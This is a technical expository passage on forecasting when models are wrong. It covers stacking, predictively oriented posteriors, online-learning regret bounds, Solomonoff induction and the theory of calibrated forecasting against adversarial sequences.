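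Stacking also treats the omitted observations as substitutes for future ones, which fails if the process changes. Suppose that after 1,000 fair flips someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 75% of the time. After 100 more flips, about 52% of all flips will be heads, so stacking will forecast 52%. The Bayesian learner usually does much better, because its odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails, and 100 flips of the new coin add about 50 to that lead. An analyst who expects changes can give recent observations more weight and, for time series, can score only forecasts made from earlier data. But no such adjustment protects against a change that has not yet shown up in the data. Bayesian updating among false models has a similar weakness, as Shalizi's remark about past success implies.

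### Spread that remains as data accumulate

The same idea applies to the parameters within one model. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the optimization that yields the ordinary posterior, but replace the average of the log losses with the loss of the averaged forecast:

−Σᵢ ln [q-weighted average of P(xᵢ | θ)] + KL(q‖prior)

Here q is the distribution over the parameters θ. SafeBayes scores hypotheses individually so that hypercompression doesn't improve the score, whereas this objective gives a mixture a better score when it forecasts better than its members. With the coin's two hypotheses and 55 heads in 100 flips, the new posterior gives the 3/4 hypothesis a weight of 0.596, which differs slightly from the stacking weight of 0.6 because of the prior.

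In the earlier example, the learner assumes that normal data have a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, so its forecasts stay too narrow. Averaging these forecasts over a normal distribution for the mean θ with a variance of 3 gives a normal forecast with the true variance of 4. The predictively oriented posterior therefore keeps a variance close to 3 however much data arrive. If the true variance is instead 1/4, the forecasts are already too wide and averaging can only widen them, so this posterior also shrinks to a point.

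McLatchie and colleagues prove a general version of this for independent data. If some mixture forecasts better than every single parameter value, then in large enough samples their method beats ordinary Bayes and approaches the best mixture. If a mixture matches the truth exactly, the forecast intervals also have the right coverage. When the model is correct, the method may forecast slightly worse than ordinary Bayes, by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as (ln n)/√n. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, a regression with 21 parameters estimated each object's redshift, the stretching of its light. The ordinary Bayesian intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%, and the new method's intervals had much better coverage.

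The remaining spread differs from ordinary uncertainty. In the example with a variance of 4, a million observations determine the mean to within about 0.004, yet the posterior for θ still has a standard deviation of 1.7. McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight of a parameter value as the share of the data that it describes best. They argue that this matches how scientists think about a failing theory, since more of the same unexplained data doesn't make them more confident in it. However, this posterior does not give a range of plausible values for the mean.

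The spread can be hard to interpret. In their analysis of 5,988 putts by professional golfers, for example, they modelled the chance of success with a standard S-shaped curve that falls with distance. The predictively oriented posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. But the data contain only the distance and result of each putt, and a single curve with a different shape could produce the same success rates. The two peaks are therefore better evidence that the assumed curve is wrong than that two groups exist.

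Two earlier methods had similar aims. Jinlin Lai and Yuling Yao (2024) searched a convenient family of distributions for the one with the best averaged forecast, while penalizing distance from the ordinary posterior. Zheyang Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a version for deterministic simulations, whose forecasts would otherwise lose all their uncertainty as data accumulated.

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) tests prediction-oriented inference on a simulated contaminant moving through porous ground, using a model that omits one of the ways the contaminant spreads. Standard inference gave narrow uncertainty around the wrong parameter values, and its forecasts missed the data. Prediction-oriented inference gave less biased estimates and forecast intervals wide enough to cover the measurements. Adding an approximate term for the missing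 physics narrowed the intervals, and they still covered the data, so the method can be combined with improvements to the model.

White and colleagues also found that the spread depends on what counts as one observation. In a simpler test with 40 measurements, the variances of the two parameters added up to 0.435 when they scored the measurements jointly and 1.956 when they scored each separately. The user has to choose between joint and separate scoring, a choice that does not arise in ordinary Bayesian updating when the measurement errors are independent.

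The method also gives up the coherence that justified the KL penalty for ordinary updating, so a learner cannot just combine the current posterior with a new observation and has to return to all the earlier data. It also takes a lot of computation, because it averages probabilities that are close to zero for most parameter values. With 100 samples, White and colleagues' estimate of the new loss was off by as much as 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the standard loss, and it needed about 10,000 samples to stabilize. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the computational problem with an approximation whose density can be calculated at any point, which lets statisticians use a much wider range of existing sampling algorithms.

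## Guarantees relative to the best predictor in a class

Stacking and predictively oriented posteriors choose weights that would have worked well on past data, so they rely on the future resembling the past. Online learning theorists do not assume this. In each round, a learner makes a forecast, sees the outcome and incurs a loss, and the outcomes can form any sequence. The theorists guarantee only that the learner will have low regret against the best predictor in some comparison class. *Competitive on-line learning* describes the goal as competing with a benchmark class of decision rules without making assumptions about how the observations arise.

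In a 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains why the theory needs regret. Statisticians usually judge a predictor by its expected loss, which requires a probability distribution, but the data here may not come from one. Regret depends only on losses on the actual sequence, so misspecification needs no special treatment. A later section discusses whether low regret is a sufficient goal for a learner.

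### A bound that holds on every sequence

If the loss is log loss, ordinary Bayesian updating already keeps the promise. Let w(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h, and let ξ(x) be the probability that the whole mixture gives to a sequence x. Then

ξ(x) = Σ w(g) g(x) ≥ w(h) h(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln [1/w(h)]

(total loss of the mixture) − (total loss of h) ≤ ln [1/w(h)]

This is the inequality from Solomonoff's convergence proof, with any hypothesis h in place of the true program. Barron's bound, which appeared in the discussion of SafeBayes, is a version for expected loss on independent draws. The limit ln [1/w(h)] does not depend on the sequence's length.

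The coin learner gives each of its two hypotheses a weight of 1/2, so its regret can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If 50 of the first 100 flips are heads, the regret is zero, as it was against the adversary. The mixture and both hypotheses lose 83.7 nats, while the true distribution would have lost 69.3. If 55 flips are heads, the 3/4 hypothesis loses 78.2 nats and the mixture 78.9, so the regret is almost as large as it can be. Neither the order of the flips nor the process that produced them affects the regret. The posterior's endless swings between the hypotheses alarm anyone who reads it as a belief about the coin, but they never raise the learner's total loss more than 0.693 nats above that of the better hypothesis.

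### Exponential weights for other losses

Many learners care about something other than log loss, such as the number of mistakes they make. Suppose there are N experts, which may be people, programs or hypotheses, and each has a loss between 0 and 1 on every round. The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, gives each expert a weight proportional to

e^(−η × the expert's total loss so far)

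This is the Gibbs posterior again, with equal prior weights. The learner can predict the weighted average of the experts' forecasts if the loss of an average forecast is never greater than the average of the individual losses, as with absolute error. Otherwise, it picks an expert at random according to the weights and uses that expert's forecast, and the guarantee applies to its expected loss.

The proof follows one number, W, which is the average of e^(−η × total loss) over the experts. It starts at 1. After T rounds it is at least 1/N times the best expert's term. By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, each round multiplies W by at most e^(−η × learner's loss + η²/8). Therefore

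(1/N) e^(−η × best expert's total loss) ≤ W ≤ e^(−η × learner's total loss + Tη²/8)

and taking logarithms gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if the learner shifts its weights too slowly, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to each round. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the sum:

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

The result comes from a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for losses up to any limit L, which multiplies the ηT/8 term by L².

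With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061 and the regret is at most 152. If the best of 100 weather forecasters is wrong about rain on 2,000 of 10,000 days, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 2,152. The excess is at most 0.015 mistakes per day on average, and this bound falls towards zero as T grows. Computing η requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) instead sets η to √(4 ln N / t) at round t, which removes this requirement but raises the regret bound to √(T ln N), or 215 in the example.

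No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(T ln N) in the worst case, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes. To see why, suppose that the outcomes are fair coin flips and that all 100 experts guess at random. Any learner expects 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest expert makes only about 4,875 on average, so the expected regret is about 125 even though no expert has any real skill.

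### Losses that allow constant regret

The coin learner's regret never exceeds 0.693, while the bound of 152 mistakes keeps growing with T. Vladimir Vovk found the property of the loss that accounts for this difference. As *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains, a loss is η-mixable if, for any forecasts by the experts and any weights wᵢ on them, the learner can find a single forecast whose loss is at most

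−(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−η × loss of expert i)

whichever outcome occurs. Vovk's aggregating algorithm makes such a forecast on every round and then updates the weights exponentially. When one adds up these limits over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total regret is at most (ln N)/η for any T. For log loss with η = 1, the limit equals the log loss of the averaged forecast, so the algorithm is ordinary Bayesian updating. Vovk also proved the converse, that only mixable losses allow constant regret.

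The difference appears when two equally weighted experts give an event probabilities of 0 and 1. Under squared error, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 whatever happens, while the experts' average loss is 1/2. Hedging reduces the learner's loss enough to offset not knowing which expert is better. Under absolute error, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1/2, so hedging gives no reduction, and any other forecast has a loss above 1/2 for one of the outcomes. The limit in the definition is below 1/2 for every positive η, so absolute error is not mixable.

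*Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) lists log loss and squared error on a bounded range among the mixable losses. For squared error with outcomes between 0 and 1, η can be 2, so a learner with 100 experts has a total regret of at most 2.3, regardless of the number of rounds. Absolute error and counting mistakes do not allow such a constant bound.

### What it costs to drop the assumption of a true rule

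Learning theorists call a problem agnostic if they do not assume that any rule in the class is right. Suppose a learner has 100 yes-or-no rules, one of which never errs. It can go with the majority vote of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so the learner makes at most six mistakes in total. Without the assumption of a perfect rule, the best general guarantee for 10,000 rounds is the one above, at most 152 more mistakes than the best rule makes.

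The gap also appears when examples are drawn independently. In realizable classification, a learned rule's error rate falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In agnostic classification, its excess error over the best rule falls as 1/√n in the worst case, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. But *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* finds that "sufficiently convex" losses, such as squared error and log loss, have the faster rate for finite classes even when the class contains no true rule, and that this matches the results for arbitrary sequences. Misspecification therefore slows learning much less under a mixable loss than under a loss that counts mistakes.

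For some infinite classes, no guarantee against arbitrary sequences is possible. The standard example is the class of thresholds. Each threshold answers "yes" for numbers at or above some cut-off between 0 and 1, and "no" below it. This class is easy to learn when examples are drawn independently and a true cut-off determines their labels. The learner can choose any cut-off between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen, and after 100 examples its expected error rate is below 2%.

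An adversary who chooses the numbers can make the same class impossible to learn. The adversary first asks about 1/2. If the learner answers "yes", the adversary declares the right answer to be "no", which places the cut-off above 1/2, and asks about 3/4. If the learner answers "no", the adversary declares "yes" and asks about 1/4. The adversary keeps halving the remaining interval in this way, so the learner is wrong on every round, although some cut-off always fits all the answers so far. A learner that answers at random is still wrong at least half the time on average if the adversary always declares the answer the learner was less likely to give. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T even though the class contains a perfect rule.

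The mixture bound does not help here because no prior can give positive weight to all of the uncountably many cut-offs, and ln [1/w(h)] is infinite for any cut-off with zero weight. However, the adversary needs numbers of unlimited precision. If all numbers lie on a grid of a million points, a learner that follows the majority makes at most 19 mistakes.

### Competing with every computable predictor

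The Solomonoff mixture can give every program a positive weight because programs, unlike cut-offs, are countable. Its convergence theorem assumes that some program generates the data, but its regret bound holds even for sequences that no program could have produced. On any sequence, the mixture loses at most K × ln 2 nats more than any predictor whose shortest description takes K bits.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two senses in which a predictor can be universal. A predictor is universally reliable if it converges to the truth whenever the data come from a computable process. Calling this truly universal requires believing that nature is computable, which is hard to assess. A predictor is universally optimal if it does about as well as any predictor that people could use. This requires only that people are limited to computable methods. Demski and Garrabrant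 make the same point about AIXI, whose prior amounts to assuming that all algorithms are computable, rather than that the world is computable.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number, so the true process is outside the class. But a short program can average over all possible chances of heads, and the Solomonoff mixture loses at most a constant more than that program does. If the program uses a uniform prior over the chances, it loses about 7 nats more than the true probabilities over a million flips of a roughly fair coin.

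A regret bound of K × ln 2 nats relative to a rival is often too pessimistic, because much of a long program may be useless for prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a sharper bound. Up to a constant, the regret is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacked. A program gains nothing from containing a billion random digits unrelated to the data. A rival can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the outcomes, such as next year's share prices.

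These bounds can be uninformative in practice. On yes-or-no data, a forecaster that always gives 50% loses ln 2 nats per observation, so it satisfies the original bound against a K-bit predictor for the first K observations without learning anything. The constants also depend on the choice of universal computer, and Sterkenburg stresses that for a given sequence, the probabilities from two such choices can differ by any factor. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the computer access to everything the learner already knows, so any method the learner could look up has a short program. This should shrink the constants that matter, but the mixture remains uncomputable.

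Sterkenburg argues that the mixture is not universally optimal because it is not computable. If people can use only computable predictors, they cannot use the mixture, and for any computable substitute one can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. Theorists have tried widening the class to predictors whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence can be approximated this way, but its forecast of the next bit cannot, because it is a ratio of two such probabilities. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists.

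A weaker guarantee holds even when the true environment is outside the class. A learner that runs 1,000 programs with equal weights has a regret of at most 6.9 nats against each of them in any environment. If the class is cut to a manageable size, the guarantee no longer covers the removed programs, but the bound still holds for those that remain. A convergence theorem, by contrast, no longer applies if the cut removes the true environment.

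### Competing with combinations of experts

Low regret guarantees little if every expert predicts poorly, so theorists look for stronger comparison classes that increase the regret bound only slightly. One way is to treat each strategy for combining the experts as an expert itself and to spread a prior over the strategies. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) derives its bounds this way.

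Suppose the coin learner predicts 1,000 flips. The first 500 include 375 heads, and then someone swaps the coin and the last 500 include only 125. Each hypothesis loses 837 nats over the whole sequence, and so does the ordinary mixture. Using the 3/4 hypothesis for the first half and the 1/4 hypothesis for the second would have lost only 562 nats. A single switch between hypotheses can happen at 999 times and in two directions, which gives 1,998 strategies. A learner with an equal prior over these strategies loses at most ln 1,998, or 7.6 nats, more than the best one.

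Keeping a weight for every strategy becomes impractical when there can be many switches. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm needs only one weight per expert. After each ordinary update, it moves a small fraction of every expert's weight to the others, which keeps every weight high enough to recover quickly. In this example, with the fraction set to 1/999, the guarantee is 8.6 nats instead of 7.6.

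*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) studies the case where the best strategy returns repeatedly to a few experts, as when a market alternates between calm and panic. The ideal bound for log loss is again the logarithm of the number of strategies. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and 20 switches, it is about 287 nats if the strategy can switch to any expert each time, and about 176 if it uses only three experts in all. Yoav Freund achieved the ideal bound with an algorithm that takes exponential time. Faster methods approximate the bound by mixing weights from earlier rounds into the current ones.

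Specialists, which Orabona calls sleeping experts, make forecasts only on some rounds. When a specialist is silent, the algorithm treats it as having made the same forecast as the learner. The learner's forecast is then the weighted average of the active specialists, and the silent rounds add the same loss to both sides of the mixture bound and cancel. What remains, for log loss, is

(learner's loss while i is active) − (loss of i while active) ≤ ln [1/w(i)]

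The earlier weather model fails only on the day after a storm, so comparing the learner with that model alone guarantees little about those days. Adding a specialist that forecasts only on those days could help. If the learner gives the specialist and the weather model equal weight, its total loss on those days is at most 0.693 nats more than the specialist's, and its total loss over all days is at most 0.693 nats more than the weather model's.

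### Learning with a simulator

Learning fails in the threshold example because the adversary can place each question where it does the most damage. Assuming that questions are drawn independently prevents this, but most real processes don't satisfy that assumption. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) proposes an intermediate assumption. The questions may depend on one another in any way, but the learner has a simulator that generates complete sequences of questions from roughly the same distribution as the real ones.

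Their algorithm first runs the simulator to find out which questions are likely to come up. Rules that agree on nearly all of these questions are interchangeable in practice, so a finite list can stand in for an infinite class. The algorithm then runs exponential weights on the list. Let d be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds. Let N now be the number of simulated sequences, and KL the divergence of the simulator from the true process over all T rounds. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

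d log T + dT/N + d × KL + T × KL / log(1 + N/T)

If the simulator is exact, the KL divergence is zero, and T simulated sequences are enough to reduce the regret to order d log T, the same as when learning from independent data.

The guarantee requires two further assumptions. The right answers must come from a rule fixed before the process generates any questions, so they cannot depend on what the learner does. That rule must also belong to the class, so realizability still holds for the answers, though not for the process that generates the questions. Errors in the simulator also weaken the guarantee considerably. Unless N grows exponentially with T, the last term is nearly proportional to T, and Voitovych and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this for every class.

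If the fixed rule is outside the class, even an exact simulator of this kind is not enough, and thresholds again provide the counterexample. The learner needs a simulator that can continue from the questions it has already seen. With one, and with a routine for finding the best-fitting rule in the class, it can achieve an expected regret of the order of

√(dT(1 + KL))

without any rule in the class being right. The number of simulations then grows only polynomially with T.

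Voitovych and colleagues also construct a universal simulator for the case where the learner knows only that some program generates the questions within a given polynomial time limit. If the program has K bits and the class contains the true rule, the regret is at most of the order of

d log T + d × K² × 2^K

The second term does not depend on T, so the average regret goes to zero for every such process. But even for a 20-bit program, that term is about 400 million times d. Another version of the algorithm reduces it to roughly d × K, but its running time grows exponentially with T.

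## Calibrated forecasts for sequences chosen by an adversary

A regret guarantee is useful only if some member of its comparison class predicts well. Calibration requires only that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time, whatever process produces the outcomes, so it doesn't depend on a comparison class.

To measure how far a set of forecasts is from this, let n(p) be the number of rounds with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. The total calibration error after T rounds is

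Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|

with one term for each forecast used. Dividing by T gives the average gap between forecasts and frequencies.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that Bayesian forecasters are certain of their own calibration. The forecaster starts with any prior over whole sequences of weather and updates it every day. Someone picks test days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows beforehand, such as "days when the forecast is close to 30%" or "days after rain". If the rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster's prior gives probability 1 that the gap between the proportion of rainy test days and the average forecast for those days shrinks to zero. This is because, under the prior, each day's outcome minus its forecast has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so the differences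 average out.

The coin learner assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, because its forecasts would converge to the correct probability for either of the two coins in its prior. But when the coin is fair, its forecast is within 0.003 of 1/4 or 3/4 on an average of more than 90% of the first 10,000 flips, and about half of those flips land heads. The total calibration error is about 2,400, or nearly 1/4 per flip.

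A Bayesian cannot correct forecasts in response to a record of miscalibration. Suppose that 80% of a long run of daily temperatures have exceeded the medians that a forecaster gave for them. Under the forecaster's prior, each temperature had an even chance of exceeding its median regardless of what came before, so the forecaster must treat the run as an unlikely coincidence that carries no information about whether tomorrow's temperature will exceed its median. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) argues that observed miscalibration may be evidence about the sequence but can never convince a Bayesian to change the inference algorithm.

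Dawid found this disturbing, because a reasonable person would not give probability zero to something that often happens to real forecasters. He advised forecasters to treat their prior like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and replace when its record is bad. He admitted that replacing the prior is incoherent by Bayesian standards and might not help. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that a full prior already specifies a response to every possible record, so no record should prompt a further change. But Kadane also thought that nobody could write down a full prior in practice, which supports Dawid's advice, because a forecaster whose prior leaves things out has not yet decided how to respond to them.

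### Why every deterministic rule fails on some sequence

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some prior would be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. An adversary who knows the prior can compute each day's forecast and make it rain with a probability that depends on the forecast but never equals it. Among the days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then converges to a number other than the forecast.

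Dawid gave an even simpler adversary the same year, the one the coin learner has already faced. This adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, so every forecast is off by at least 1/2. The errors never cancel, because all days with the same forecast have the same weather. Any deterministic rule, Bayesian or not, therefore has a total calibration error of at least T/2 over T days.

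The coin learner kept its regret at zero against this adversary by alternating its forecasts between 1/2 and 3/8, but its calibration error averaged 0.56 per flip, so low regret does not imply calibration.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, goes further and argues that any deterministic forecaster is calibrated only on a set of sequences that is rare in a topological sense. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence. Whatever one player adds, the other can follow it with enough outcomes that go against the forecasts to ruin the forecaster's calibration. Belot concludes that if rationality requires Bayesian beliefs, it requires certainty of success at a task where failure is typical. However, the topological sense of "typical" is unusual. By the same standard, sequences in which the proportion of heads converges are rare, although repeated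 flips of any coin produce one with probability 1.

### Randomized forecasts that work on every sequence

Dawid's adversary must know today's forecast before it chooses today's weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can guarantee an average calibration error that goes to zero, whatever weather the adversary chooses, if the adversary knows the method and the history but not the result of today's draw. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it appeared in 1998, seven years after the first version.

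In his 1995 proof, Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error, and the rest comes from chance variation in the weather. If the forecaster uses each value on about T/N days over T days, the number of rainy days among them typically differs from its expected value by at most ½√(T/N). Over all N values this adds up to ½√(NT), or ½√(N/T) per day. When T = N³, the daily amount is also 1/(2N), so the average error is at most 1/N.

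This shows only that for each adversary there is a forecaster who does well against it. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a game with finitely many moves has a good enough reply to every randomized strategy of the opponent, then the player also has a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can therefore guarantee an expected average error of at most 10% after 1,000 days, or 1% after a million, without knowing anything about the adversary.

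The forecaster needs very little randomness. Sham Kakade and Foster showed that it can calculate a forecast deterministically and then round it at random to a nearby value. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, showed that the spacing between the possible forecasts limits how small the error can stay. Suppose the adversary sees the probability of each possible forecast for the day, but not which one the forecaster picks, and these forecasts are always at least Δ apart. The adversary can then repeatedly bring the average error back to at least Δ/4, either on forecasts above 1/2 or on the others. A forecaster who only announces whole percentages therefore cannot keep both errors below 0.0025 permanently. Reducing them to zero requires ever finer values.

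### Defensive forecasting

The minimax argument shows that a good forecasting strategy exists but does not construct one. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer found a simple construction in 2005 and called it defensive forecasting. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as bookkeeping, because it chooses each forecast to offset past errors and makes no assumption about the future.

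In the simplest case, the forecaster only has to make its average forecast match the overall proportion of 1s in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and forecasts 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. After the first round, this rule just repeats the previous outcome. After T rounds, the average forecast and the proportion of 1s differ by at most 1/T on any sequence. But on the sequence 010101…, every forecast after the first is wrong.

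Calibration requires the errors to balance separately around each forecast value. Let pₛ be the forecast in an earlier round s, and yₛ the outcome. For each candidate forecast p, the algorithm calculates

S(p) = Σ k(p, pₛ) × (yₛ − pₛ)

where k is a continuous measure of similarity that is largest when the two forecasts are equal. Errors at forecasts close to p therefore count most. The algorithm then chooses the next forecast as follows:

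1. If S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between. Find such a point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast that value.

The proof follows the squared size of the accumulated errors. If the new forecast is p and the outcome is y, this quantity grows by

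2(y − p) × S(p) + (y − p)² × k(p, p)

The first term is never positive. In step 1, y − p is at most zero and S(p) is at least zero. In step 2 the signs are reversed, and in step 3 S(p) is zero. The square therefore grows by at most a constant per round, so the accumulated error after T rounds is at most a constant times √T. This bound holds for either outcome, so it holds even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

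The algorithm is deterministic, so by Oakes's theorem it can't be calibrated in the ordinary sense on every sequence. It guarantees a weaker property, smooth calibration. Randomly rounding its forecasts to a grid can bring them closer to ordinary calibration. On a grid with steps of 0.05, for example, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. Perdomo and Recht show that with about T^(1/3) grid values, the error at any one value is at most on the order of T^(2/3).

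### How small the total error can be

Hart's argument gives a total calibration error of T/N, which is T^(2/3) when T = N³. Foster and Vohra's result gives the same rate, and nobody found a better one for more than two decades. As for lower bounds, fair coin flips force an error of order √T, and in 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant described an adversary that forces T^0.528.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues improved both bounds in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They proved that some forecaster achieves an exponent below 2/3, without calculating how far below, and that no forecaster can achieve an exponent below 0.54389, even if the adversary ignores the forecasts. Their proofs use a game on a row of cells. In each round, the first player points to an empty cell. The second player may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and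 then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants as many signs as possible to remain at the end.

Each cell represents a narrow range of probabilities. A plus means it has rained more often than was forecast in that range. If the chance of rain later falls below that forecast, the forecaster can use the same forecast again so that the new errors cancel the old ones. This corresponds to erasing the plus. The remaining signs represent errors the forecaster never had a chance to cancel.

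Dagan and colleagues proved their upper bound using the minimax theorem, which did not give them a practical algorithm. In July 2026, Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* gave an algorithm with a running time of roughly T^3.5. That counts as efficient in complexity theory, but 10,000 rounds would take about a hundred trillion steps. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* proved the first bound with an explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the upper bound for a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. As of early December 2026, the best possible exponent could still be anywhere between 0.54389 and 0.66294.

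### Smooth calibration

Ordinary calibration error is very sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Suppose half of T outcomes are 1s and the forecast is always 1/2. The calibration error is zero. But if someone adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every forecast value occurs only once, and the total calibration error jumps to about T/2.

Smooth calibration avoids this by testing nearby forecasts together. Take any function f with values between −1 and 1 that never changes by more than its input does. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that any such function can give to

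Σ f(pₜ) × (yₜ − pₜ)

Nearby forecasts get nearly equal weights, so their errors can cancel, which is why a deterministic forecaster can succeed. Against Dawid's adversary, the forecaster could alternate between 0.5 and 0.499. It never rains after a forecast of 0.5 and always rains after 0.499, so the ordinary calibration error is about 1/2 per day. The smooth error is close to zero, because every forecast is about 1/2 and it rains on half of the days.

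The example also shows that smoothly calibrated forecasts can be a poor guide for decisions that depend on a cutoff. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

In 2025, Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a deterministic forecaster whose forecasts over T rounds can be made perfectly calibrated with changes totalling at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 rounds, this is an average change of about 0.02. On fair coin flips, a forecaster can do better than order √T. If it always forecasts 1/2, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ from their expected values by about 0.4√T. But if it forecasts slightly more than the true 1/2 after a surplus of heads, until the surplus disappears, its smooth error falls to a power of log T, as Qiao and Letian Zheng showed in 2024. They proposed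 a different adversary, which forces an error of only order T^(1/3).

In November 2026, Ji and Gu, in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that √T is unavoidable after all, with proof ideas partly developed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their adversary keeps a running total S of outcomes minus forecasts and makes the next outcome 1 with probability

1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3

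If S reaches r, the adversary chooses 1 in every remaining round, so S cannot decrease. If S reaches −r, the adversary chooses 0 in every remaining round, so S cannot increase. In both cases the smooth error is at least r.

A forecaster who wants to avoid this has to push S back towards zero. When S is positive, the chance of a 1 is above 1/2, and the forecast has to be higher still. The forecaster's high forecasts are therefore too high and, by symmetry, its low forecasts are too low. Weighted by f(p) = 1/2 − p, these errors add up instead of cancelling. With a fair coin, the corrections added little error because the forecasts stayed close to 1/2, where f is almost zero. Ji and Gu's adversary moves the chance away from 1/2 just when the forecaster needs to correct, which forces an expected error of at least (9/155)√T. This is only about 6 for 10,000 rounds, so the bound establishes the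 growth rate but not the best constant.

### Calibrated forecasts without information

A forecaster can be calibrated and useless. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, consider weather that alternates between rain and no rain. They compare forecasters by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. This score is the sum of two parts:

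Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast, and is low if the forecaster gives different forecasts to wet and dry days.

| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
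|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a worse Brier score than the miscalibrated one who gives 75% and 25%. *Experts Don't Cheat* describes a similar trick for mathematics. A program can give every statement in a collection a probability equal to the fraction of the collection that is true, and it will be nearly calibrated without being able to prove anything.

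Foster and Vohra's theorem implies that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test on any sequence. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the same is true of any test that lasts a fixed number of rounds and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. Whatever strategy nature uses, a forecaster who knows it would almost certainly pass, so by the minimax theorem there is a single randomized strategy that almost certainly passes on every sequence. Vovk and Shafer extended the idea to endless sequences, as V'yugin explains, by treating a test as a gambler who bets against the forecasts. If the gambler announces in advance how it will bet on each possible forecast, a randomizing forecaster can prevent it from becoming infinitely rich. Passing such tests therefore does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the process.

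Calibration scores can penalize forecasters for reporting probabilities they know to be correct. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair and says 1/2 every time has a larger expected smooth calibration error than one who adjusts the forecasts to offset past surpluses of heads or tails. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* finds that all the existing measures it examines are far from truthful, meaning that a forecaster can substantially reduce the expected penalty by announcing something other than the true probability. To remedy this, it proposes a smooth measure based on subsamples of the rounds.

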